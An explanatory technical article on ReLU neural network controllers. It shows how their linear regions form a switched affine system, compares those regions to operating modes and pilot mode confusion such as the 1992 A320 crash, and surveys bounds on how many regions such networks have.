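# Linear regions of ReLU neural network controllers as operating modes

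## What are a linear region, a mode and a hybrid system?

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a physical system, computes an input for it and applies that input. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a pendulum or a room with a heater, and call the plant and its controller together the closed loop. Traditionally an engineer wrote the controller's formula, or control law, but researchers now often train a neural network instead. A very common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), divides the plant's range of states into parts and uses a simple formula in each. Those parts are the network's linear regions. When the plant's state moves from one region to another, the control law changes, which is roughly what an engineer or a pilot means by a change of mode.

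### A cart and a two-unit network

A cart on a straight track must stop at a mark. Its state is d, the distance still to go in metres, and v, its speed towards the mark. The controller chooses the acceleration u, up to one metre per second squared in either direction. One workable rule computes s = d − 2v, which is large when the cart is far away and slow, and negative when it is close and fast. It then sets u to s, limited to the range from −1 to +1. This forms a closed loop, because the acceleration changes the speed, the speed changes the distance, and the rule uses both to set the acceleration.

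Two hidden units are enough to compute this. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the total z through the ReLU function max(0, z). While z is negative or zero the unit outputs zero, and people say that it is off. When z is positive the unit outputs z itself and is on. The cart's network is

u = −1 + max(0, s + 1) − max(0, s − 1)

and it behaves as follows.

| Value of s | First unit | Second unit | Acceleration | What the cart does |
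|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ −1 | off | off | u = −1 | brakes as hard as it can |
| −1 < s ≤ 1 | on | off | u = s | eases towards the mark |
| s > 1 | on | on | u = 1 | accelerates as hard as it can |

A cart released at rest twelve metres from the mark accelerates for about three seconds, passes through the middle row in under a second, brakes for nearly two seconds, then returns to the middle row and settles without overshooting.

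The affine pieces come from the shape of the ReLU function. (An affine formula is a straight-line formula that may include a constant, such as u = Kx + k.) Each unit's output has a single kink, with a straight line on either side. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the network's output can bend only where some unit has its kink, here at s = −1 and s = 1. A unit's kink lies along a line when there are two inputs and along a plane when there are three. Deeper networks are also piecewise affine. Within each piece created by the first layer, a second-layer unit receives affine inputs, so its kink cuts that piece along a straight boundary. The boundary may change direction where it meets an earlier unit's kink, which is why Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use the term "bent hyperplanes". A network of any depth has finitely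 many pieces because it has finitely many units, each either on or off.

### Activation regions and linear regions

The activation pattern of an input lists which units are on and which are off, usually as a string of ones and zeros. The cart's network has the patterns 00, 10 and 11. It never has 01, since s cannot exceed 1 without also exceeding −1. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the activation regions cover the whole input space without overlapping (*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, 2025). Each region is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality per unit. This makes it a convex polyhedron, so a straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

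A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine law. In the cart's network the linear regions and the activation regions coincide, but they would differ if we added a third unit, max(0, s), with an outgoing weight of zero. This unit would switch on at s = 0 and split the middle activation region in two, but the acceleration would be u = s on both sides. The network would then have four activation regions but still three linear regions.

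An outgoing weight of exactly zero is a contrived case. Hanin and Rolnick give a more natural one, in which a whole layer may switch off for some inputs, so that the earlier units have no effect on the output. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a milder version with six units in two layers and two inputs, x and y. Their network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation regions, of which five are wedges of the plane and two are rays, which have no area. But the function follows only three laws. The output is 0 in the upper left quarter of the plane, −x in a 45-degree wedge next to it, and −y everywhere else. That last linear region spans 225 degrees, so it is not convex, and it contains three of the five wedges. Two of these wedges merge below the horizontal axis because the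 first-layer unit that turns on as x becomes positive feeds only a unit that is already off, so the output is still −y.

The literature has no agreed definition of a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions and decline to recommend one because the right choice depends on the purpose. Some authors count activation patterns, which depend on the particular weights, while others consider only the function, so that two networks computing the same function have the same regions. For a feedback loop, the connected definition, which Hanin and Rolnick also use, seems sensible because the plant is affected only by the control law, and a unit that switches without changing the law has no physical effect. Activation regions are still useful because a program can read the pattern directly from the units, whereas it must compare laws to find which activation regions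 belong to the same linear region. The difference between the two is also usually small. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost any choice of weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

### Hybrid automata

Unlike the cart's controller, a thermostat stores whether the heater is on. Describing it takes both a continuous quantity, the temperature, and a discrete one, the heater's setting. Systems that mix the two are called hybrid systems. The standard way to write one down is as a hybrid automaton, which has four parts and which *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) describes as a finite-state machine whose states carry continuous dynamics.

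The modes are the discrete states, here "heating" and "off". Each mode has a flow, a differential equation for how the continuous state changes while the system is in that mode. In "off" the room cools towards the outdoor temperature, and in "heating" the same equation has an extra term for the heater. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold as long as the system stays in that mode, for instance that the temperature in "heating" is at most 22 degrees. Each transition between modes has a guard, a condition under which the system may switch, such as a temperature of at least 21 degrees for the switch from "heating" to "off". The guard allows the heater to switch off once the room reaches 21 degrees, and the invariant forces it to do so by 22. If the transition back to "heating" has a guard at 19 degrees, a room at 20 degrees may be in either mode, so the temperature alone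 does not determine the mode.

The cart fits the same scheme, with the modes "accelerate", "ease" and "brake". In "accelerate", the invariant is s ≥ 1, the flow decreases d at rate v and increases v at rate 1, and the guard towards "ease" is s ≤ 1. The invariant and guard overlap only at the boundary s = 1 because the network has no memory, so the current state determines the region and therefore the law. Abate and colleagues use this correspondence, with each region of a trained ReLU network and its affine law corresponding to one on/off configuration of the units.

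### The modes that a person tracks

A mode in a hybrid automaton is a formal mode, meaning that it is defined in the model, whether or not anyone has heard of it. Pilots and anaesthetists use "mode" to mean an operating mode, which is a way of behaving that the operator of an automated system is expected to know and keep track of. An operating mode has a name, is covered in training, and usually has an indicator. A mode can be both formal and operating, as the thermostat's "heating" mode is.

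Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which operating mode is active. The best-known suspected case is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. During a descent, the A320's autopilot could hold either a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode) or a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode). Pilots set both targets with the same knob, read them in the same window, and switched between modes with a push-button. According to the FAA's case history *Airbus A320-111*, a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". Investigators concluded from the cockpit recording that the crew meant to fly the 3.3-degree slope. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later.

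In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the French Commission of Investigation called confusion between the two modes probable and said that the control's design by its nature favoured such mix-ups. The confusion was never proved, and in the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) the Commission could not wholly exclude an autopilot failure, though it thought one very unlikely. The two pilots were also communicating badly and skipped required call-outs, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The Commission did not think training would solve the problem, because it expected lapses in cross-checking to recur however well airlines trained their crews. The manufacturer later made a modest change to the window, which now shows vertical speed with two more digits, as "-3300".

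Pilots also lose track of modes in much less dramatic circumstances. In research collected in Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission with events planted to test their knowledge of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65 percent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the mode for abandoning a landing was available. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, an abstract in NASA's archive, attributes such problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves and predicting what comes next.

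Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error was too narrow for modern autopilots. It came from devices like word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. A modern autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a set altitude or is about to leave its safe range. They also describe the 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore, where the aircraft's state changed the effect of a pilot's action. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the autopilot went into a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which idles the engines and holds speed by lowering the nose. The crew found out ten seconds before impact. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, the published version of the paper, again describes the supervisor's burden as tracking which mode the automation is in and what it is doing.

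With a ReLU controller, every change of region is the kind that worried Sarter and Woods, because it happens when the state moves, without anyone pressing anything. For the cart this hardly matters. Its three regions have obvious names because a person wrote the rule before building the network. When a controller is trained, the network exists before anyone has written down its rule. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained a network on almost the same task, with position and velocity as inputs, acceleration as output and a target to reach. It had two hidden layers of eight units, and training by trial and error placed the boundaries between its regions. They note that engineers have long designed piecewise affine controllers by hand, for example through gain scheduling, in which the controller's settings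 change with the operating conditions. But in those controllers an engineer chooses the boundaries and can tell the operator where they are.

A learned controller comes with no such list of modes, and no panel indicator shows when it crosses a boundary. Yet its weights define a complete set of formal modes, each with an exact control law and exact boundaries, and a computer can work out which one is active at any instant. Can these formal modes, either as they are or after merging, serve as operating modes that a person could learn, recognise and anticipate?

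## How does a ReLU controller turn a feedback loop into a switched affine system?

The cart's three laws are visible in its formula because the network has only two units. Larger networks need some matrix algebra, but the same method works at any size and is exact.

### The law inside one region

A ReLU unit multiplies its weighted input by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. So once you fix an activation pattern, each layer's ReLU step becomes multiplication by a known matrix D. This matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on, a 0 for every unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Take a network with two hidden layers, where x is the plant's state, u is the command, the W's are weight matrices and the b's are vectors of constants:

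h1 = max(0, W1x + b1), h2 = max(0, W2h1 + b2), u = W3h2 + b3

With the pattern fixed, this turns into

h1 = D1(W1x + b1), h2 = D2(W2h1 + b2), u = W3h2 + b3

Only multiplications and additions remain. Substituting each line into the next gives u = Kx + k, where

K = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

k = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

Extra layers only make the matrix products longer. Karg and Lucia (2020) describe trained controllers this way in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*. In *On the Piecewise Affine Representation of Neural Networks*, Robinson (2019) remarked that researchers had focused on counting the regions and paid little attention to writing out the laws.

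The same substitution gives the region's boundaries. If a first-layer unit is on, its row of W1x + b1 must be at least zero, and if it is off, that row must be at most zero. The same conditions apply to each second-layer unit's row of W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2, which is also affine in x because D1 is fixed. These inequalities, one per unit, bound the region. Many of them are usually redundant, and Karg and Lucia discard those. If no state satisfies all of the inequalities, as with the cart's pattern 01, the pattern never occurs.

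The cart's two hidden units both have the weights (1, −2) on (d, v). Their constants are 1 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −1, and the output constant is −1. For the pattern 10, D1 keeps the first unit and deletes the second, so K = (1, −2) and k = 1 − 1 = 0. This gives the "ease" law, u = d − 2v, which applies where d − 2v + 1 ≥ 0 and d − 2v − 1 ≤ 0.

A program does not even need to multiply the matrices. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, get K from the derivative of the network's output at a single point inside the region, which standard deep-learning software computes automatically, and then get k by subtracting Kx from the output. Finding the law in force at a given moment is therefore cheap. (Finding every region is a much larger job.)

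Real actuators have limits, and one might expect these to spoil the picture. They don't. Karg and Lucia prove that two further ReLU layers can clip each command to a range from lo to hi exactly:

clipped u = lo + max(0, (hi − lo) − max(0, hi − u))

The clipped controller is still a ReLU network, with some new regions where a command is at its limit, like the cart's "accelerate" and "brake" regions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) uses the same construction and points out that the extra layers introduce no error into its analysis.

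### Closing the loop

Suppose the plant is linear and moves in time steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the plant would move on its own, and B describes how the command pushes it. While the state is in region i, the command is K_i x + k_i. Put that into the plant's equation and collect terms:

x(t+1) = (A + BK_i)x(t) + Bk_i

This is a switched affine system because each region has its own matrix and constant term, and the state determines which pair applies. Jouret and colleagues derive the same expression for continuous-time plants, like the cart, with the rate of change of x on the left instead of the next state.

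Nothing in the plant has changed between regions. The matrix A is the same everywhere, and the switching comes entirely from K_i and k_i.

### A controller with five regions

García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, work with a plant that has two states and two commands, and a controller with two hidden units and two output units. Their matrices, with a semicolon between rows, are

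A = [−0.17, 0.17; 0.41, 0.71], B = [0.2, 0.32; 0.66, −0.5]

W1 = [0.7, −0.7; 0.7, 0.7], W2 = [0.86, −0.5; 0.5, 0.86]

The output units are ReLUs too, so the control law in a region is K = D2 W2 D1 W1. All the constants are zero, so the command at the origin is zero and the origin is an equilibrium. The zero constants also make every boundary pass through the origin, so the regions are wedges.

The first hidden unit is on where x1 > x2 and the second where x1 > −x2, so the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2 divide the plane into quarters.

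In the left quarter both hidden units are off, so the controller outputs zero. In the top quarter only the second hidden unit is on. It feeds the first output unit through the weight −0.5, so that output stays off, and the second output is 0.86 × 0.7(x1 + x2) = 0.602(x1 + x2). In the bottom quarter only the first hidden unit is on, and both outputs are positive.

In the right quarter both hidden units are on, so the output units receive W2W1x, which is 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 for the first and 0.952x1 + 0.252x2 for the second. The second is positive throughout the quarter. The first is positive only where x2 < 0.265x1 (0.265 ≈ 0.252/0.952), so the line x2 = 0.265x1 splits the quarter in two. This gives five regions with five different laws.

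| Region | Where | Command (u1, u2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right | −x1 < x2 < 0.265x1 | 0.252x1 − 0.952x2, 0.952x1 + 0.252x2 | 0.185x1 + 0.060x2, 0.100x1 − 0.044x2 |
| Upper right | 0.265x1 < x2 < x1 | 0, 0.952x1 + 0.252x2 | 0.135x1 + 0.251x2, −0.066x1 + 0.584x2 |
| Top | x2 > x1 and x2 > −x1 | 0, 0.602(x1 + x2) | 0.023x1 + 0.363x2, 0.109x1 + 0.409x2 |
| Bottom | x2 < x1 and x2 < −x1 | 0.602(x1 − x2), 0.35(x1 − x2) | 0.062x1 − 0.062x2, 0.632x1 + 0.488x2 |
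| Left | x1 < x2 < −x1 | 0, 0 | −0.17x1 + 0.17x2, 0.41x1 + 0.71x2 |

García Soto and Prabhakar, however, list eight pieces. Their algorithm uses the hidden layer to split the plane into P1 to P4, and the output layer to split the space of hidden-layer outputs into Q1 to Q4. The piece Rij contains the states in Pi that the hidden layer sends into Qj. R11, R12, R22, R21 and R41 each have their own dynamics, while R33, R34 and R44 share theirs. The paper defines only some of the indices, but the rest follow if the eight pieces are to cover the plane. R11 and R12 must be the two right-hand wedges, R22 the top and R41 the bottom, which leaves R33 and R34 for the left quarter.

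In the left quarter the hidden layer's output is exactly (0, 0). That point lies on the edge of every Qj, and the algorithm's splits include their edges, with ≤ on one side and ≥ on the other. So R33 and R34 appear to be the same wedge, listed twice. R21 needs the second hidden unit to output zero within the top quarter, which happens only along its border with the left quarter. R44 similarly shrinks to the border between left and bottom. On this reading the eight pieces are five wedges, one duplicate and two rays with no area. (The algorithm's conventions would produce further duplicates, such as R31, if one applied them strictly, so the published list follows no single rule.)

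Surplus pieces cannot make García Soto and Prabhakar's stability proof wrong, but anyone who took their list for a list of modes would count three too many. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) avoids part of the problem by requiring an affine region to have a non-empty interior, which rules out the rays.

The loop starts at x = (100, 0). Both hidden units output 70, so the commands are 0.86 × 70 − 0.5 × 70 = 25.2 and 0.5 × 70 + 0.86 × 70 = 95.2. Without these commands, the plant would move to (−17, 41). The commands add (35.5, −31.0), so the next state is (18.5, 10.0).

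| Step | State | Region | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 0) | Lower right | (25.2, 95.2) |
| 1 | (18.50, 10.03) | Upper right | (0, 20.1) |
| 2 | (5.01, 4.64) | Upper right | (0, 5.9) |
| 3 | (1.84, 2.38) | Top | (0, 2.5) |
| 4 | (0.90, 1.17) | Top | (0, 1.2) |

The state crosses x2 = 0.265x1 on the first step and x1 = x2 on the third. It then stays in the top region and roughly halves at each step. If the lower-right law had still applied at step 1, the first command would have been −4.9 instead of 0.

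A discrete-time trajectory need not visit neighbouring regions in order. From (100, −90), which is also in the lower-right region, the next state is (13.1, 14.0). That state is in the top region, so the trajectory skips the upper-right region.

### What happens at a boundary

A ReLU controller's command does not jump at any boundary, whereas a heater's output jumps when its thermostat switches. At (1, 1), on the right-hand half of the line x1 = x2, the upper-right law gives u2 = 0.952 + 0.252 = 1.204, and the top law gives 0.602 × 2 = 1.204. At (1, −1), on the line x1 = −x2, the lower-right and bottom laws both give (1.204, 0.7). Along x2 = 0.265x1, the laws on both sides give zero for the first command, and along the two edges of the left quarter both commands are zero.

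This must happen because max(0, z) is continuous. A unit's output is zero when it switches, so the rest of the network receives the same values whether the unit counts as on or off. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the result for networks of any depth. Continuity also explains why overlapping edges cause no problems. *ShardNet* (2026), a paper on training neural controllers under constraints, requires the outputs of a piecewise affine function to agree wherever its regions meet, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) can count a unit with an input of exactly zero as both on and off.

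The two laws agree on the boundary, and the difference between them grows in proportion to the distance from it. Between the two right-hand wedges, u1 differs by 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 and u2 does not differ. Thuan and Camlibel (2012), in *On the existence, uniqueness and nature of Carathéodory and Filippov solutions*, study systems with two affine laws that meet at a plane c·x + f = 0. When the laws agree on that plane, their matrices can differ only by a column times a row, A1 − A2 = gcᵀ. Movement along the boundary therefore has the same effect under both laws, and only movement across it has a different effect.

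When the state crosses a boundary between a ReLU controller's linear regions, the command does not jump, but it responds differently to later movement. In the A320's two descent modes, by contrast, the same digits on the same dial commanded very different descents. A ReLU controller spares the pilot that kind of surprise, but the pilot also feels no kick when the mode changes.

A continuous controller can still be very steep. If the cart's rule were "1000s, limited to the range from −1 to +1", the acceleration would swing from full braking to full throttle while s changed by only 0.002. In practice that is a jump, and nothing in the architecture prevents training from producing a rule that steep.

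Continuity also settles whether the loop's future is well defined. There is little doubt about this in discrete time, since each state has one command and so one successor. In continuous time, a control law that jumps can leave the equation with no solution. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a point that moves at speed 1 to the left when x > 0 and at speed 1 to the right when x ≤ 0. A point starting at 0 has to move right, but as soon as it does, it has to move left, so no smooth motion satisfies the equation. Under a weaker notion of solution, due to Filippov, the point stays at 0. Engineers sometimes want this behaviour, and in sliding mode control they deliberately steer a system onto a surface where the law jumps.

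Designed switches often change a system's dynamics abruptly. In one of Thuan and Camlibel's examples, a valve lets water into the first of two connected tanks while the level in the second is below 1. When that level reaches 1, the valve shuts and the inflow drops immediately from its full value to zero.

A linear plant with a ReLU controller follows a continuous piecewise affine law, which has finitely many pieces, each with a finite slope. Between any two states, the law changes by at most L times the distance between them, where L is the steepest of those slopes. This is called the Lipschitz property, and as Cortés explains, it guarantees that exactly one solution starts from each state. Continuity alone would not guarantee this. In Cortés's counterexample, a point moves at a speed equal to the square root of its distance from 0. Because the speed rises infinitely steeply at 0, the point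 can rest there for any length of time and then leave, so infinitely many solutions start from the same state.

So the sequence of regions is as well defined as the motion. According to *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016), a piecewise affine system with a continuous right-hand side cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time (Zeno behaviour), provided any outside input is reasonably well behaved. It could still switch a great many times per second.

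These guarantees depend on the units being continuous. Jouret and colleagues note that a binary step unit, which outputs 0 or 1, is also piecewise affine, and the output of a controller with such units can jump. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) adds adjustable jumps to ReLU units so that networks can model systems with jumps. When all the jumps are zero, these networks reduce to ordinary ReLU networks.

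### Nonlinear plants

Most real plants are not linear. If the state's rate of change is a general function f(x, u), then in region i it becomes f(x, K_i x + k_i), which is usually not affine, so the loop still switches, but between nonlinear laws. For a pendulum with a motor at the pivot, gravity contributes a term in the sine of the angle, which stays in the equation in every region.

With a nonlinear plant, the regions stay the same because their boundaries depend only on the network's weights. The same controller has the same regions on a pendulum as on a crude linear model of one, although the behaviour inside each region differs. Each starting state also still has a unique future, as long as f has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. However, the equation of motion inside each region is no longer affine, so methods that rely on an affine equation are no longer exact.

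*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) considers a middle case, in which the plant's own motion is piecewise linear and the command enters through a fixed matrix. The closed loop is again piecewise affine, but each of its pieces is the overlap of a piece of the plant and a region of the controller. The loop may therefore follow several equations of motion within one controller region, and none of them can be determined from the network's weights alone.

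The network may take inputs other than the state. For example, some controllers in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) also take the target and the current constraints. The regions then divide the larger space of all these inputs, so an operator who enters a new target can move the controller into another region and change its control law, even if the plant's state has not changed.

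### Commands held between samples

A digital controller needs time to compute, so it calculates a command at each sampling instant and holds it until the next, as *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) describes. If the plant is linear, its state at successive samples again follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with A and B recalculated for the sampling interval, so the sampled closed loop is again exactly a switched affine system.

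Between samples, the command depends on the region the state was in at the last sample, even if the state has since left it. If the cart is released at rest twelve metres from the mark, it is moving at about 3.1 metres per second when s falls to 1, and s is dropping by about 5 per second. If the controller samples ten times a second, s can fall to about 0.5 before the command changes. The cart spends up to a tenth of a second in the "ease" region under the "accelerate" command, and the acceleration then drops from 1 to about 0.5 in a single step. With one sample per second, the cart could miss "ease" and go straight from full acceleration to full braking.

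So the law remains continuous as a function of the state, but the command changes over time in steps, which shrink as sampling gets faster. An indicator of the law in force would have to show the region of the last sampled state, since the present state may already be in another region. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that a held command gives a unique solution even if the underlying controller is only piecewise continuous, so uniqueness is, if anything, easier to guarantee here.

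### Smooth units

Many controllers use smooth units such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. Drgoňa and colleagues show that the masked-matrix formula still works formally for these units. The 0 or 1 on the diagonal becomes the ratio of the unit's output to its input, after subtracting any output at zero input. For a ReLU, that ratio is always 0 or 1, so it stays constant across a region. For tanh, it changes with the input, from 0.997 at 0.1 to 0.76 at 1 and 0.48 at 2. One can still write u = K(x)x + k(x), but K is different at practically every state, so there are no regions to list.

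If the cart used u = tanh(s), it would behave much as before, braking at nearly full strength for s below −3 and easing near zero. But the network would have no definite point where braking ends and easing begins. An engineer could put the boundary at s = −1 or s = −2 with equal justification, so the modes would depend on the engineer's choice.

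## How many linear regions does a controller have?

The cart's controller has three regions and García Soto and Prabhakar's example has five, so an operator could learn either list in a few minutes. Larger networks can have millions of regions. The number depends on how many units, layers and inputs the network has. Mathematicians have worked out the largest possible count and the typical one, and for deep networks the largest possible count is much larger than the typical one.

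### One hidden layer

Each of N hidden units is either on or off, so there are 2^N possible activation patterns and at most 2^N activation regions. For the cart's two units this gives four, but the true number is three. For 64 units it gives about 1.8 × 10^19, which is useless as an estimate. The bound is loose because it ignores geometry. Most patterns, like the cart's 01, don't occur for any input.

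For a network with one hidden layer, there is an exact formula for the number of regions. Each unit's kink is a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. With two inputs the hyperplanes are lines. The k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into k segments. Each segment splits one existing region in two, so the k-th line adds k regions. The uncut plane is one region, so m lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions.

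With three inputs, the earlier planes cut each new plane along lines, and every piece of the new plane splits one region of space. So the m-th plane adds as many regions as m − 1 lines make in a flat plane. The same step works for any number of inputs. For m units and n inputs it gives

maximum number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky's work of 1975. If there are at least as many inputs as units, it reduces to 2^m. Otherwise it is much smaller, and it rises steeply with the number of inputs. For 64 units it gives:

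| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 |
| 6 | 83,278,001 |

A controller with one hidden layer normally has this maximum number of regions. Randomly placed hyperplanes are almost always in general position, meaning that nudging them slightly does not change the number of regions, and hyperplanes in general position always reach the maximum. Training therefore moves the boundaries without changing the number of regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained single-layer networks with 16 units and two inputs, and every one had exactly 137 regions (1 + 16 + 120).

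The cart's network is an exception because a person designed it. Its two boundaries, s = −1 and s = 1, are parallel, so it has three regions instead of four. Serra and colleagues prove that one can replace n in the formula with the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions among the units' weights. Both units have the weights (1, −2), so the rank is 1 and the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3.

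### Folding the input space

In a deeper network, a later unit's boundary can bend and so pass through more regions than a straight one could. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. They showed this by constructing a network that folds its input space.

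The idea is easiest to see with one input x between 0 and 1. Let two units compute

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length, so every value of t below 1 comes from two inputs. If a second layer applies the same function to t, its output has four straight pieces. After L layers there are 2^L pieces, from only 2L units. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units makes at most 21.

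A layer with n inputs and m units can fold each coordinate into ⌊m/n⌋ parts (m/n, rounded down) by using a separate group of units for each coordinate. This divides a cube of inputs into ⌊m/n⌋^n smaller cubes, and the layer maps all of them onto the same cube. Any cut that a later layer makes in that cube therefore appears in every smaller cube. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) reuses this construction and writes out the resulting folding map.

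For L layers of width m, the maximum is therefore at least

⌊m/n⌋^(n(L − 1)) × [C(m, 0) + … + C(m, n)]

A controller with two inputs and four layers of 16 ReLU units can have about 36 million linear regions. Each of the first three layers can fold the plane into 8 × 8 = 64 squares, and the last layer can make 137 regions in each of the resulting 64³ squares. A single layer of the same 64 units would have at most 2,081 regions.

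### A tighter upper limit

Serra and colleagues improved the upper bound by counting how many dimensions of the input remain at each layer. For example, García Soto and Prabhakar's controller has two hidden units and two output units. The hidden units cut the plane into quarters. In the quarter where both are on, their outputs vary in two dimensions, so the two output units can cut it into at most four parts. In the two quarters where only one is on, the outputs vary along a line, which two cuts divide into at most three parts. Where both are off, the outputs are constant, so that quarter stays as one part. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, compared with the crude bound of 2^4 = 16. The controller actually has five regions.

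The general bound has the same structure. It is the sum of the products

C(m1, j1) × C(m2, j2) × … × C(mL, jL)

where m1, m2 and so on are the widths of the layers. Each j runs from 0 up to the number of inputs or the width of its own layer, whichever is smaller, and it also cannot exceed m_i − j_i for any earlier layer i. These extra caps account for the units that are off in earlier layers, which leave the later ones less to cut. For two inputs and four layers of 16 units the caps never take effect and the bound is 137^4, or about 352 million. So the true maximum for that architecture lies somewhere between 36 million and 352 million.

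A narrow early layer restricts every layer after it, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. If the first layer has only one unit, all later boundaries are parallel, because the rest of the network receives a single number. Serra and colleagues also prove that depth does not always raise the maximum number of regions. If a network has at least as many inputs as units, one wide layer can have more regions than several layers of equal width with the same total number of units. This can happen with images, which have hundreds of inputs. A controller usually has a handful of inputs and many more units, so depth does raise its maximum.

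Serra and colleagues also introduced a method for counting a network's regions exactly. They give each unit a 0-or-1 variable, add linear constraints that tie it to whether the unit is off or on, and use an optimisation program to find every combination of values that some input can produce. They applied the method to small two-layer classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, each with 22 units, and trained ten networks for each way of dividing the units between the layers. The counts changed with the layer widths much as the bound does.

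### Why trained networks have far fewer

The folding construction works only if each fold lines up with the next, and nothing ensures this when the weights are random or trained. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested this on a related network by Telgarsky, which uses 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants, and most of the structure disappeared.

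The explanation starts with a network that has a single input. A unit switches where its weighted input passes through zero, so to switch many times, its weighted input has to swing back and forth across zero many times. The unit's constant shifts the whole curve up or down by a random amount, so unless the swings are large, most of them miss zero. An average unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries whichever layer it is in, and the number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, N.

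In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extend this to n inputs. They prove that, on average over random weights, the number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most

(T·N)^n / n!

when there are at least as many units as inputs. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem needs four assumptions. The weights must come from a continuous distribution, and so must the constants, even once all the weights are fixed. The slope of each unit's response to the network's input must stay within limits on average. Finally, the constants must not bunch too tightly around any value. The number T depends on how well the last two conditions hold. (Depth can enter through T, since in a very deep and narrow network the slopes can become large.) For the whole input space, they argue less formally that the average is at most about N^n/n!, which is roughly the single-layer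 formula when N is much larger than n.

Hanin and Rolnick say that nothing guarantees the third and fourth assumptions will hold during training. To test the effect of training, they counted the regions that a two-dimensional slice of the input space passes through as networks learned to classify MNIST digits. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, and it never grew exponentially. They then tried to increase it by training three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels on random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. For this network, the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorising more points produced more regions, but only by a small constant factor, and on the hardest version the network failed to learn at all. Changing the learning rate or the initial size of the weights made little difference.

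The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that in some of these experiments the shallow networks had slightly more regions than the deep ones. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth mainly affects how much the count varies between networks. With one layer the count does not vary, because the formula fixes it.

More units also bring the boundaries closer together. Hanin and Rolnick report in the earlier paper that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary in the MNIST networks stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. If the same holds for controllers, doubling the number of units roughly halves the average disturbance needed to push the state into another region.

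None of these networks was a controller. The MNIST task has 784 inputs and no feedback, and random labels on random points do not resemble a control problem. The theory applies to any task that meets its assumptions, which gives some reason to expect similar numbers in control.

### Theoretical bounds against actual counts

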